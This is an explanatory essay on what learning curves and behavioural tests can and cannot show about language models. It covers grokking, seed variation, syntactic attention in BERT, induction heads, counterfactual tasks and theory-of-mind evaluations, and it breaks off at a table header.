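
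A smooth curve doesn't show that learning was gradual either, because the averaging problem applies to skills as well as to learners. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* works this out for a learner that masters each situation completely the first time it meets it and knows nothing about it before then. If all K situations are equally common, the error after D examples is about

e^(−D/K)

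Now suppose that a few situations are common and most are rare, with the k-th most common one occurring in proportion to 1/k^(1+β). The error then falls roughly in proportion to

D^(−β/(1+β))

With β = 1, a hundred times as many examples cut the error to a tenth. This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve that large neural networks produce, but the learner is only filling in a lookup table one entry at a time. The paper derives power laws from two other mechanisms and concludes that we can't infer a learner's structure from its curve. The lookup-table learner can't generalise, so it is a poor model of a language model, but it shows that smooth improvement doesn't rule out memorisation.

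Chance also complicates the reading of a learning curve. Each training run starts from a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights. Suppose that a model of any size scores 90% if it acquires an ability and 10% if it doesn't, and that larger models are steadily more likely to acquire it.

| Runs that acquire the ability | Average score | Score of the middle run |
|---|---|---|
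| 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% |

As model size increases, average performance across seeds rises steadily, but the typical run's performance jumps. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably see a jump too, and different seeds might put it at a different size. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues proposed that many sudden breakthroughs arise this way. In their experiments, changing only the seeds could turn a smooth curve over model size into an abrupt one.

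Variation between seeds differs from the scoring explanation because the gap between successful and failed runs is real on any measure. But it still undermines the claim that an ability appears at a particular size. Large models are so expensive to train that developers seldom repeat a run with another seed, so nobody knows how much of most published jumps was due to luck.

### What a curve can exclude

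A learning curve can rule out a hypothesis that predicts a specific shape. For example, the hypothesis that a learner's error shrinks by the same fraction on every trial, and that its performance always reflects this, predicts a curve that is steepest at the start. A single learner whose curve stays flat for 100 trials and then rises quickly refutes this hypothesis, provided that the measure is continuous and the improvement is too large to be chance. It does not refute gradual learning in general, because adding a threshold, as Harris did, or a gate makes a gradual account fit the curve.

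Falling curves can be informative too. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* proves that a learner of the kind it describes can't get worse if it never forgets and its conditions stay the same. Viering and Loog review learning methods that get worse with more data, so each of these methods must forget, face changing conditions, or learn in a way the proof doesn't cover.

The shape is much less helpful for identifying what a learner has acquired. Suppose a model's accuracy on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 jumps from 30% to 100%. A model that never carries would get about 30% of these sums right, so it may have just learned to carry. But a lookup table that held a random 30% of the answers and then gained the rest would produce the same jump. The errors before the jump can help distinguish these explanations. If the model had never carried, it should have failed on exactly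 the sums that need a carry. That pattern would be strong evidence that it has since learned to carry, though it wouldn't show whether the model keeps the carried digit in an internal state.

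## What happens inside a model when its performance jumps?

Researchers can measure both a network's performance and its internal activity at each checkpoint. They can then compare a jump in the learning curve with the internal changes at the time, and see what someone who saw only the curve would have got wrong.

### A long wait before the jump

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported an unusually long delay between learning the training items and succeeding on new ones. They trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table and got almost all of that half right in under 1,000 updates. It improved very little on the other half until about 100,000 updates, and took close to a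 million to get nearly all of it right. They named this late generalisation grokking.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the network trained on 25 to 30% of a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, it needed 40 to 50% more updates to generalise for each percentage point of the table removed from training. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait five to eight times as long. For one complicated formula, the networks never generalised within the allotted training, even with 95% of its table.

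After 50,000 updates, the division network answered problems it had trained on almost perfectly but performed roughly at chance on new ones. Someone who tested it then would naturally have concluded that it had memorised a table. After the jump, the same observer would probably have said that it had suddenly discovered the rule.

### Three phases behind one jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the inside of a network during such a delay. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums. The network fitted these quickly but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums.

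The finished network used the clock algorithm on five circles. The numbers from 0 to 112 wind round each circle a different number of times, which is the circle's frequency, and the network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden activity that carried these frequencies, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell to half that of the intact network.

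They could then apply two progress measures, quantities that track a mechanism as it forms, to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output scores, so it measures how well the general mechanism works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them should disrupt answers from the clock algorithm but not memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies.

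| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network kept answering the training sums correctly but relied less and less on memorised answers. A benchmark made of those sums would have shown no change. The general mechanism was also improving, but performance on new sums stayed flat because the remaining memorisation still interfered. If the general mechanism raises the right answer's score by 4 and the remaining memorisation raises a wrong answer's score by 6, the network gives the wrong answer.

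Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The general mechanism needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once it works, the rule favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. However, the million-update run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so this can't be the whole explanation for every case. (One proposal is that the training procedure itself can have a similar effect.)

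The observer at epoch 9,000 would have been wrong because "table or procedure" left out the possibility that the network contained both. Both progress measures use only the network's output scores, so an observer with the scores for every sum could have calculated them without looking inside the network. But that observer would have had no reason to look at those five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew about only because they had analysed the inside of the finished network.

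### Is grokking the moment of understanding?

People often describe grokking in terms of understanding. For example, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) write in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* that grokking exposes "a mismatch between fitting and understanding". They propose that networks first fit the training data and then slowly discard irrelevant detail. In their experiments, the information a hidden layer carried about the input began to fall at about the time the network began to generalise.

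This description is partly right, because after the jump the addition network can do sums it has never seen, which is good evidence of a general ability. But it is misleading about timing, since most of the general mechanism developed during the delay before the jump. The mechanism was still improving around the jump, when restricted loss fell faster. The delay also adds nothing to the evidence of ability. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, performance on old and new sums improved together, and a network that learned this way would give equally good evidence of a general ability.

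Grokking also occurs in learners that hardly anyone would credit with understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of its inputs. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a learner predicts

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the right answer is always x₁. In training, x₁ is 1 or −1 and x₂ is always 0, but in the test x₂ is also 1 or −1. A prediction counts as right if it is within 0.5 of the answer. Let w₁ start at 0 and w₂ at 10. Each update moves w₁ a tenth of the way towards 1, and weight decay shrinks both weights by 0.1%.

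The learner gets every training item right within ten updates. The training items provide no information about w₂, so only weight decay reduces it. Its value after n updates is 10 × 0.999ⁿ, which doesn't fall below 0.5 until n is about 3,000. Test accuracy is zero until around that point and then jumps to 100%. The learner learns nothing new at the jump, because it had the right value of w₁ almost from the start. Setting w₂ to zero after ten updates would have produced perfect test accuracy immediately.

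Miller and colleagues induced grokking by adding inputs containing spurious information. They suggest it may be possible in any learner whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of tables where Power and colleagues had found it. According to Barez and colleagues, the size of the initial weights controls whether grokking happens. If an experimenter can add or remove the delay before a network generalises by choosing different starting weights, the delay is a poor sign of what the network has understood.

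Another account describes grokking as a change in how the network learns. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this account to Kumar and colleagues (2024). At first, training is "lazy", meaning that the network's hidden features stay close to their random starting values and the network fits the data mainly by combining them in different proportions. Later, training becomes "rich" and changes the features themselves. This account fits modular addition well, since random features contain no circle on which to add.

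A result that Truong and colleagues credit to Mallinar and colleagues also supports the account. Mallinar's group found grokking on modular arithmetic in a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between cases and has no neural network. Their version learned which features should count towards similarity, and they proved that on this task it can learn features that carry out essentially the clock algorithm. But a shift to feature learning can't explain every case of grokking, because grokking also occurs in ordinary linear regression, which takes its inputs as they are and has no features to learn.

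Mechanistic accounts have made some successful predictions. Barez and colleagues describe an account by Varma and colleagues, who treated grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising mechanism and argued that weight decay favours the more efficient one. From this account, Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects, which they then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops short of full accuracy. Competition between mechanisms explains both grokking and ungrokking without assuming that a network gains understanding in the first and, presumably, loses it in the second.

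### Forecasting and delaying the jump

Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. Truong and colleagues tried to do so with a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. They recorded how evenly the variation in hidden activity was spread over the d available directions:

spectral entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d

Here pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k. The measure is 1 if every direction has an equal share and 0 if one direction has all of it. In a network with 128 directions, variation spread evenly over 19 of them would give a value of about 0.61.

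In all ten runs on modular arithmetic, the entropy fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 updates before the network generalised. A formula based on the entropy also forecast when the network would generalise, on average 12,370 updates ahead. The average error was 4.1%, but the margin of error was 6,000 updates either way, about half the warning time.

To test whether the fall in entropy mattered, Truong and colleagues mixed the hidden activity so that the entropy could not collapse. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 updates. When they also kept the overall size of the weights on its normal course, the delay was about 8,300 updates, so a change in weight size doesn't explain it. However, mixing the hidden activity could slow learning for many reasons besides its effect on entropy.

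Entropy also collapsed in simpler networks that never generalised, so anyone using it to forecast a jump in those networks would have been wrong. The statistics also need some caution, because the paper gives a correlation of −0.248 with a confidence interval of −0.049 to 0.050, which doesn't contain the correlation.

### Syntax in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied a jump in a model trained on language rather than modular addition. The model, BERT, learns by predicting hidden words in text. It has many separate attention units, called heads, and after training some of them concentrate on grammatical partners. In "builds ugly nests", one head may connect "nests" with its verb and another with its adjective. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by checking how often the best head for each grammatical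 relation gave the most attention to the right partner.

In each of three training runs, this structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 updates. The structure then levelled off, but the loss kept falling, and soon afterwards the model's grammar scores rose sharply. The grammar test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

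The learning curve alone would have shown a model getting suddenly better at predicting words and then at judging grammar, but not that a change in attention came first. Comparing finished models would also have missed the connection. Across 25 trained copies of BERT, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the attention structure and the grammar score. Perhaps a model needs only a certain amount of the structure, and any more makes no difference.

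Chen and colleagues considered whether the training procedure might have caused the jump. If each update had suddenly started changing the weights more, ordinary progress would have taken fewer updates and looked like a jump. The planned step size was already declining slowly at the time, so it could not have caused the jump. To rule out less obvious causes, they replotted the curves against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the approximate total distance they had travelled, instead of the number of updates. The jumps remained in all three cases, and also when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures.

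To find out whether grammar depended on the structure, the researchers changed what the model was trained to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatical partners)

A positive λ discourages the structure and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 updates.

| Treatment of the structure | Ordinary loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
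| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure lowered the grammar score, and the gap had grown by 300,000 updates, when the model scored 62% with the structure suppressed and 75% without suppression. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing even without the structure. Some of the ability the test measures must therefore come from something else. This supports a weaker conclusion than that of Chen and colleagues, who say the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar.

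The penalty could also have damaged something else, since it discourages attention between related words whatever the model uses that attention for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a closely related pattern might be responsible for the rise in grammar scores. Their best reply is that the rise still came after the structure when they made the structure appear earlier or later, which a coincidence of timing in ordinary training would not explain.

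The suppressed model's loss also began to fall sharply, at about 6,000 updates, which was earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues found signs that this model was learning to use more distant words instead of grammatical neighbours. Because similar drops in loss accompanied different internal changes in the two models, an observer could not have used the pattern in ordinary BERT to infer that the suppressed model had developed syntactic attention.

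### Jumps that the average loss hides

A large language model's loss usually falls smoothly, but the average can hide abrupt changes. Suppose a concept affects one token in 10,000, and the model's loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0004, which is too small to notice on a graph.

Researchers have begun to follow individual examples through training. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues that recorded learning curves for a million tokens of unseen text over five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, and did so at consistent points across runs, so these changes are unlikely to be chance events in a single run.

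POLCA, a method that Kangaslahti and colleagues published in 2026, looks for abrupt learning without anyone naming the skill in advance. It splits the change in each example's loss by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups examples whose losses followed similar paths. According to Barez and colleagues, the groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, with no visible event in the overall loss. This is strong evidence that a smooth average can hide sudden learning. However, the groups come from losses and weight changes, so they don't by themselves identify the mechanism that produces the better predictions.

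Researchers know much of the mechanism in one well-studied case. After the sequence A B C A B, a model can predict C by finding the earlier B and copying what followed it. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The overall loss curve had only a small bump in that window, but the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a passage and the loss on the 50th changed sharply as the model became better at using earlier text.

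Olsson and colleagues also changed the network's design to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never did, and deeper models made the transition sooner. This complements the BERT experiment because the researchers produced an ability by helping its proposed mechanism form. The individual components need not change suddenly, though. In controlled settings, Singh and colleagues found that many heads gradually became induction heads and that their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

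Other researchers track features from checkpoint to checkpoint. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. Barez and colleagues summarise several such studies from 2025 and 2026. Features for particular tokens and surface patterns form first, and more abstract ones, including features shared between languages, form later. A typical feature starts as noisy activity and becomes coherent, and then the direction that represents it keeps drifting before it settles.

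A probe trained on one checkpoint may fail on the next because the feature it detects has moved, even though the model still has it. The parts that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm persists, and some induction heads later take on a different role. Researchers who have confirmed an explanation at one checkpoint therefore need to check it again at another, even if the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

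It is less clear how much of the grokking research carries over to large language models. Developers train these models on far more data, with far fewer passes through it, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the quantitative results transfer. However, Truong and colleagues cite a 2025 report of grokking-like behaviour in pretraining, where the transition happened at different times for different material.

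### What timing adds

Measurements over time can refute a proposed mechanism. The falling restricted loss showed that the addition network did not build its general procedure at the moment of the jump, though that had been a reasonable idea. If BERT's grammar scores had risen before the attention structure appeared, the structure could not have caused the rise.

Finding the expected order, with the mechanism forming before the ability appears, is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because much changes early in training and many of those changes will precede any given ability. The observed order can also depend on the measurements. Chen and colleagues date an onset by the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply, so a sensitive internal measure might show an earlier onset than an insensitive test of the ability. Widely spaced checkpoints can make successive changes look simultaneous.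 The order does give researchers a short list of candidate mechanisms to investigate and a time at which to intervene.

A more ambitious use of internal changes would be to predict a jump in performance before it happens. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits a model uses to recall facts formed while its factual knowledge was on a plateau, before it improved rapidly. But in nearly all such cases, researchers identified the mechanism in the finished model and then looked for it in old checkpoints. Until they have announced forecasts in advance and counted the false alarms, it is doubtful that an internal change is a good guide to what a model will do next.

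The claim that the addition network represents the sum of its two inputs doesn't depend on this history, because the evidence for it comes from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues found that a wave in a + b accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in hidden activity along each of the ten directions, and that the network could not add without those directions.

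## Which tests separate a general ability from a shortcut?

Most people who test a language model can't examine its activations, but they can choose what to ask it. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that the horse was reacting to the questioner, so he had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to. A horse that could add would have done just as well, but Hans mostly failed. He had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number of taps.

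Pfungst named a simpler explanation, worked out where it predicted a different result, and tested it there. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, argue that AI researchers should adopt such methods from the study of animals. They see a similar case in image recognition, where some networks identify objects about as accurately as people do but fail on images with changes too small for a person to notice. These networks rely mostly on surface features such as texture.

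Pfungst's test was a control condition, a case in which a subject using the shortcut would perform differently from one with the ability. It removed cues from the questioner, but it would not have caught a horse that had memorised the answers to a few dozen common questions. Passing a control rules out only the shortcuts that would have led to failure on it.

### New questions and altered questions

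New items can show whether a model has memorised the answers, but they have to be as difficult as the old ones. If 47 + 38 was in the training text, 46 + 39 is a good new item to compare it with, because both sums need one carry and equal 85. A model that does equally well on the old and new sums across many such pairs is not relying on memorised answers. It may still be using a rule that works only for sums of this kind.

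In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. The steps needed to solve each problem stayed the same. According to *Reason from Future* (2025), accuracy fell in every model, although such changes should not matter to a system that can reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data.

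*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and disputes that conclusion. A hard problem tends to stay hard when the names change, so fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent tests. Once the analysis allowed for this, the drop was statistically significant in only 8 of the 20 models. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result among 20 models, so the altered problems probably were harder for some of them.

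The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers. Finding the price of 73 boxes at $86 each takes the same reasoning as 7 boxes at $8, but the arithmetic is harder. The larger numbers explained part or all of the drop in several models. Where a drop remained after accounting for them, it was sometimes because the model was weak at arithmetic and sometimes because it mixed up which quantity belonged to what. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

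A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often a model repeats its answer to an identical problem with how often it gives the same answer to an equivalent version. The problems concern relations such as left and right, taller and shorter, and a made-up direction. Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, repeated its answers to identical problems 95 to 98% of the time, but its consistency across equivalent versions was about 13 points lower, so the wording affected its answers beyond ordinary variation. It was still more consistent across versions than the newer Qwen3.5-27B.

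### Changing the rules of the task

A model could pass all these tests by memorising a method for each type of problem. A counterfactual task changes the method too, by altering an assumption that normally holds. In base 9, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. For 47 + 38, the units add up to fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so the answer is 86. A model that still adds in base 10 will answer 85.

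In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on the usual and altered versions of eleven tasks. The altered versions included arithmetic in bases other than ten and a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the altered rules. The models often did better than chance on the altered versions, but consistently worse than on the usual ones. This counts against the models using a fully general method, though it doesn't show that they had only memorised the usual versions.

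In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found similar gaps between common and rare tasks, even where neither version was the default. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy, but from the second letters with only 3%. It sorted words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and in reverse order with 32%. To check whether reverse order was simply harder, the researchers also had it sort numbers, for which both orders are common in text. Its accuracy was 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

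Later models have closed much of this gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. It scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones. But when o1 had to sort lists in which every word began with the same letter, a harder task, it again did better in alphabetical than in reverse order. Nearly perfect scores on two versions of a task can therefore hide a difference that appears on harder items.

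A model that adds correctly in base 9 might convert the numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the answer back, or it might have learned base-9 addition as a separate skill from examples. Wu, Qiu and colleagues found that the models they tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11. An altered task is useful for telling these possibilities apart only if it is also rare in the training text.

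### How far the shortcut gets by itself

A low score on base-9 sums may look like partial success when it isn't. A model that ignores the instruction and adds in base ten will still be right whenever no column reaches nine, as in 42 + 31. If all digits from 0 to 8 are equally common, 45 of the 81 possible pairs in each column add up to eight or less. The shortcut therefore gets

(45/81)² ≈ 31%

of two-digit sums right. A score of 31% is then no evidence that a model can add in base 9, even though guessing would get almost nothing right.

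When researchers can't calculate such a baseline, they can build a system that can use only the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues did this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). Their test gives a system two sentences, and the system must classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. They trained a simple classifier that was given only the second sentence. It got about 67% right on one widely used dataset, where guessing would get about 33%. It could do this because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as using "nobody" more often in contradictions.

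A score of 67% on this set is no evidence that a model compares the two sentences. A model that scores 90% must be using information the classifier lacked, but that could be another clue, such as how many words the sentences share. Researchers can remove the items that the classifier gets right, but the remaining items may still contain clues that the classifier missed.

### Transfer to a different format

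*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes an experiment by Zentall and Hogan on whether pigeons can learn the relation "same". They used circles and plus signs to train some pigeons to choose the shape that matched a sample and others to choose the one that differed. They then moved all the birds to red and green stimuli, where half kept their old rule and half had to learn the opposite one. The colours were equally new to both halves, so keeping the rule should not have helped if the birds had learned only how to respond to particular shapes. The birds that kept their rule did better, and Zentall and Hogan concluded that pigeons can learn identity or difference.

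Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4 on a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, its accuracy was zero for most shift sizes. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy to 32% on average. On the equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, it was nearly perfect. So GPT-4 could do the shifting but had trouble doing it with letters.

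Success in both formats may not show that a language model uses the same procedure for each. Its training data is so large that it may include a format researchers consider new, and the model may have learned the two versions separately.

### What characteristic mistakes reveal

All these designs depend mainly on whether a model succeeds. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) recommends concentrating instead on signatures, which are the errors, biases and limits that a particular mechanism would produce. For example, answering 75 for 47 + 38 is a signature of adding without carrying.

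Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues used this method with New Caledonian crows in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* (2016). After learning to push down a platform with their beaks to release food, some of these crows start dropping stones onto it through a tube. They may understand that a heavy falling object exerts force, or they may only be trying to make something touch the platform. The researchers offered 12 crows blocks that weighed either 15 grams or 1 gram. Only the heavy blocks worked, so crows that understood force should have preferred them.

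Only two crows dropped any blocks. One dropped a single light block, and the other dropped 22 light and 12 heavy ones. The crows might have been unable to feel the difference in weight, so the researchers trained the 11 birds that had not completed the task to drop objects down the tube. These birds then chose a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. The result is good evidence that the crow that dropped 34 blocks did not understand force, but that bird was not among the 11, and one bird is little evidence about crows in general.

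For language models, McCoy and colleagues derived a signature from how developers train them. A system trained to predict text should favour probable text, even in a task with only one right answer. For a coded message, the reasoning goes:

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well the message fits the code, and the second measures how common such a message is. If the cipher is fully determined, only one message fits and the second factor makes no difference. If one letter is uncertain, "a bridge of their owl" might fit the code nine times as well as "a bridge of their own". But if "a bridge of their own" is a thousand times as common, the system should still rate it about 111 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models calculated this formula, not that they actually do so.

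The 51% and 13% figures for GPT-4's decoding, mentioned earlier, come from tests with a shift of 13. GPT-4's errors also went in the predicted direction. When the researchers replaced one word in a sentence with an unlikely one of similar spelling, GPT-4 produced the likely word more often than the right one, for example turning "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". With a shift of 10, which is rare, its output no longer followed the code and sometimes contained famous lines, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

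GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the size of the shift. It decoded 82% of messages correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A general procedure for moving each letter back by any given number should not work for 1 and 3 but fail for 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in text, so GPT-4 may have learned a separate table of letters for each. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, though, because 13 is the most common of the three and GPT-4 did worse on it than on the others. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that GPT-4 failed because it reads tokens and couldn't identify individual letters. In a separate test, it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly.

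Failing at a shift of 2 is evidence against a general procedure, or at least against one that works without intermediate steps. Drifting towards likely sentences is not, because a general procedure that sometimes makes mistakes could have the same bias. People copying out an odd sentence, for example, also tend to correct it.

o1's accuracy depended less on how common the shift was, but it still depended on how probable the message was. With a shift of 13, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. o1 did about as well with a shift of 12 as with 13 on the most probable messages, but worse on less probable ones. A general procedure that sometimes makes biased errors would produce roughly this pattern. o1 also used more tokens on improbable messages and, in some tasks, on rare versions of the task that it answered almost perfectly. Token use can therefore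 show a difference that accuracy does not, which matters more as models improve, because a model that makes no mistakes on a task leaves no errors to analyse.

Researchers can also test whether a model's answers follow the same pattern as people's. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments on common sense. On text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. People's own answers were consistent enough to reach 93%. This gap counts against the claim that models judge such cases as people do. It doesn't show that the models judge badly, because many questions, such as who is to blame for an accident, have no agreed answer.

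### The dispute over false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. A standard test of this in children uses false beliefs. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. Someone who takes Sam's point of view will say she expects chocolate.

Kosinski gave stories of this kind to language models and reported in early 2023 that a version of GPT-3.5 solved over 90% of them, about as many as nine-year-olds. The stories were new, so memorised answers couldn't explain the result. However, a model could have succeeded by following the rule "people believe the label".

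Ullman tested for such rules in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one alteration, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate. This ruled out the hypothesis that the model reliably tracked what Sam could see. Ullman argued that a few clear failures should outweigh a high average. However, a single failure can have other causes, such as the model missing what "transparent" implies.

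In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues extended these checks to more models and six kinds of task. The models had some success, but it was not robust, so the problem extended beyond Ullman's few stories and beyond one model.

In the 2024 version of his study, Kosinski added controls. Each of the 40 tasks had a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to get all eight right. Guessing between two answers would solve about one task in 256, and assuming that the character believes the label fails when the character opens the bag and looks inside. The GPT-3.5 version that had scored over 90% now solved 20%. Scoring eight stories together explains some of the fall, but a model with an independent 93% chance of getting each story right would still solve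 56% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing a key fact. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, scored higher than people on the faux pas test.

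Further controls reversed both conclusions about faux pas. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the fact, they found that Llama 2's advantage was illusory and probably came from a tendency to answer that people didn't know things. GPT-4 could infer what the speaker probably knew but had avoided committing to an answer. Ranking the two models by their original scores would have put them in the wrong order.

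Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the disagreement to researchers not having settled what the tests are for. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same computations. Strachan's results largely answer the first question for GPT-4, but stories with right and wrong answers are a poor way to answer the second.

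In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play repeated games against a program to try to identify the computations behind their choices. In one game, the player is an employee who can work or shirk, and the program is an employer who can inspect or not. The employee does well by anticipating the employer. The researchers fitted several strategies to each player's choices over 150 rounds. A "habit" player repeats whatever has worked before. A "tracking" player predicts the employer's next choice from its past choices. An "influence" player also considers how the employer will react to the player's own choices. The researchers then simulated the best-fitting strategy to check whether it behaved like the player.

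| Player | Best-fitting strategy | Rounds worked, actual and simulated | Changes of choice, actual and simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence | 34% and 35% | 46% and 48% |
| GPT-5 | Influence | 34% and 32% | 53% and 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | Habit | 5% and 59% | 4% and 9% |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict first | Influence | 47% and 44% | 70% and 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, told to predict first | Influence | 23% and 26% | 22% and 29% |

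GPT-4.1's results show why the simulation was necessary. The habit strategy fitted its choices better than the alternatives did, but a player following it would have worked in most rounds, whereas GPT-4.1 almost always shirked. The influence strategy fitted Gemini's choices best, yet Gemini's stated predictions about the employer were less accurate than a coin toss. Finding that a strategy fits a model's choices best is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons that way.

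The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with meaningless letters for the three moves and opponents programmed to reason at three different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. It also did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. A single fixed habit would be unlikely to produce this. The comparison with people was not entirely fair, because GPT-5 saw the last ten rounds written out and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds.

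These games leave open the same alternative explanation as the experiments in which chimpanzees took food behind a person's back. GPT-5 may have represented what its opponent expected, or it may have worked out how the opponent's moves depended on earlier moves. The second method could have been enough, because the opponents were programs with no beliefs. The controlled stories and the games make guessing, repeating labels and fixed habits poor explanations of what the stronger models do, but they don't distinguish a model that represents beliefs from one that has learned detailed regularities about what people see, say and do.

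### What a pass leaves open

| Design | Rival explanation it tests | What remains possible after a pass |
|---|---|---|
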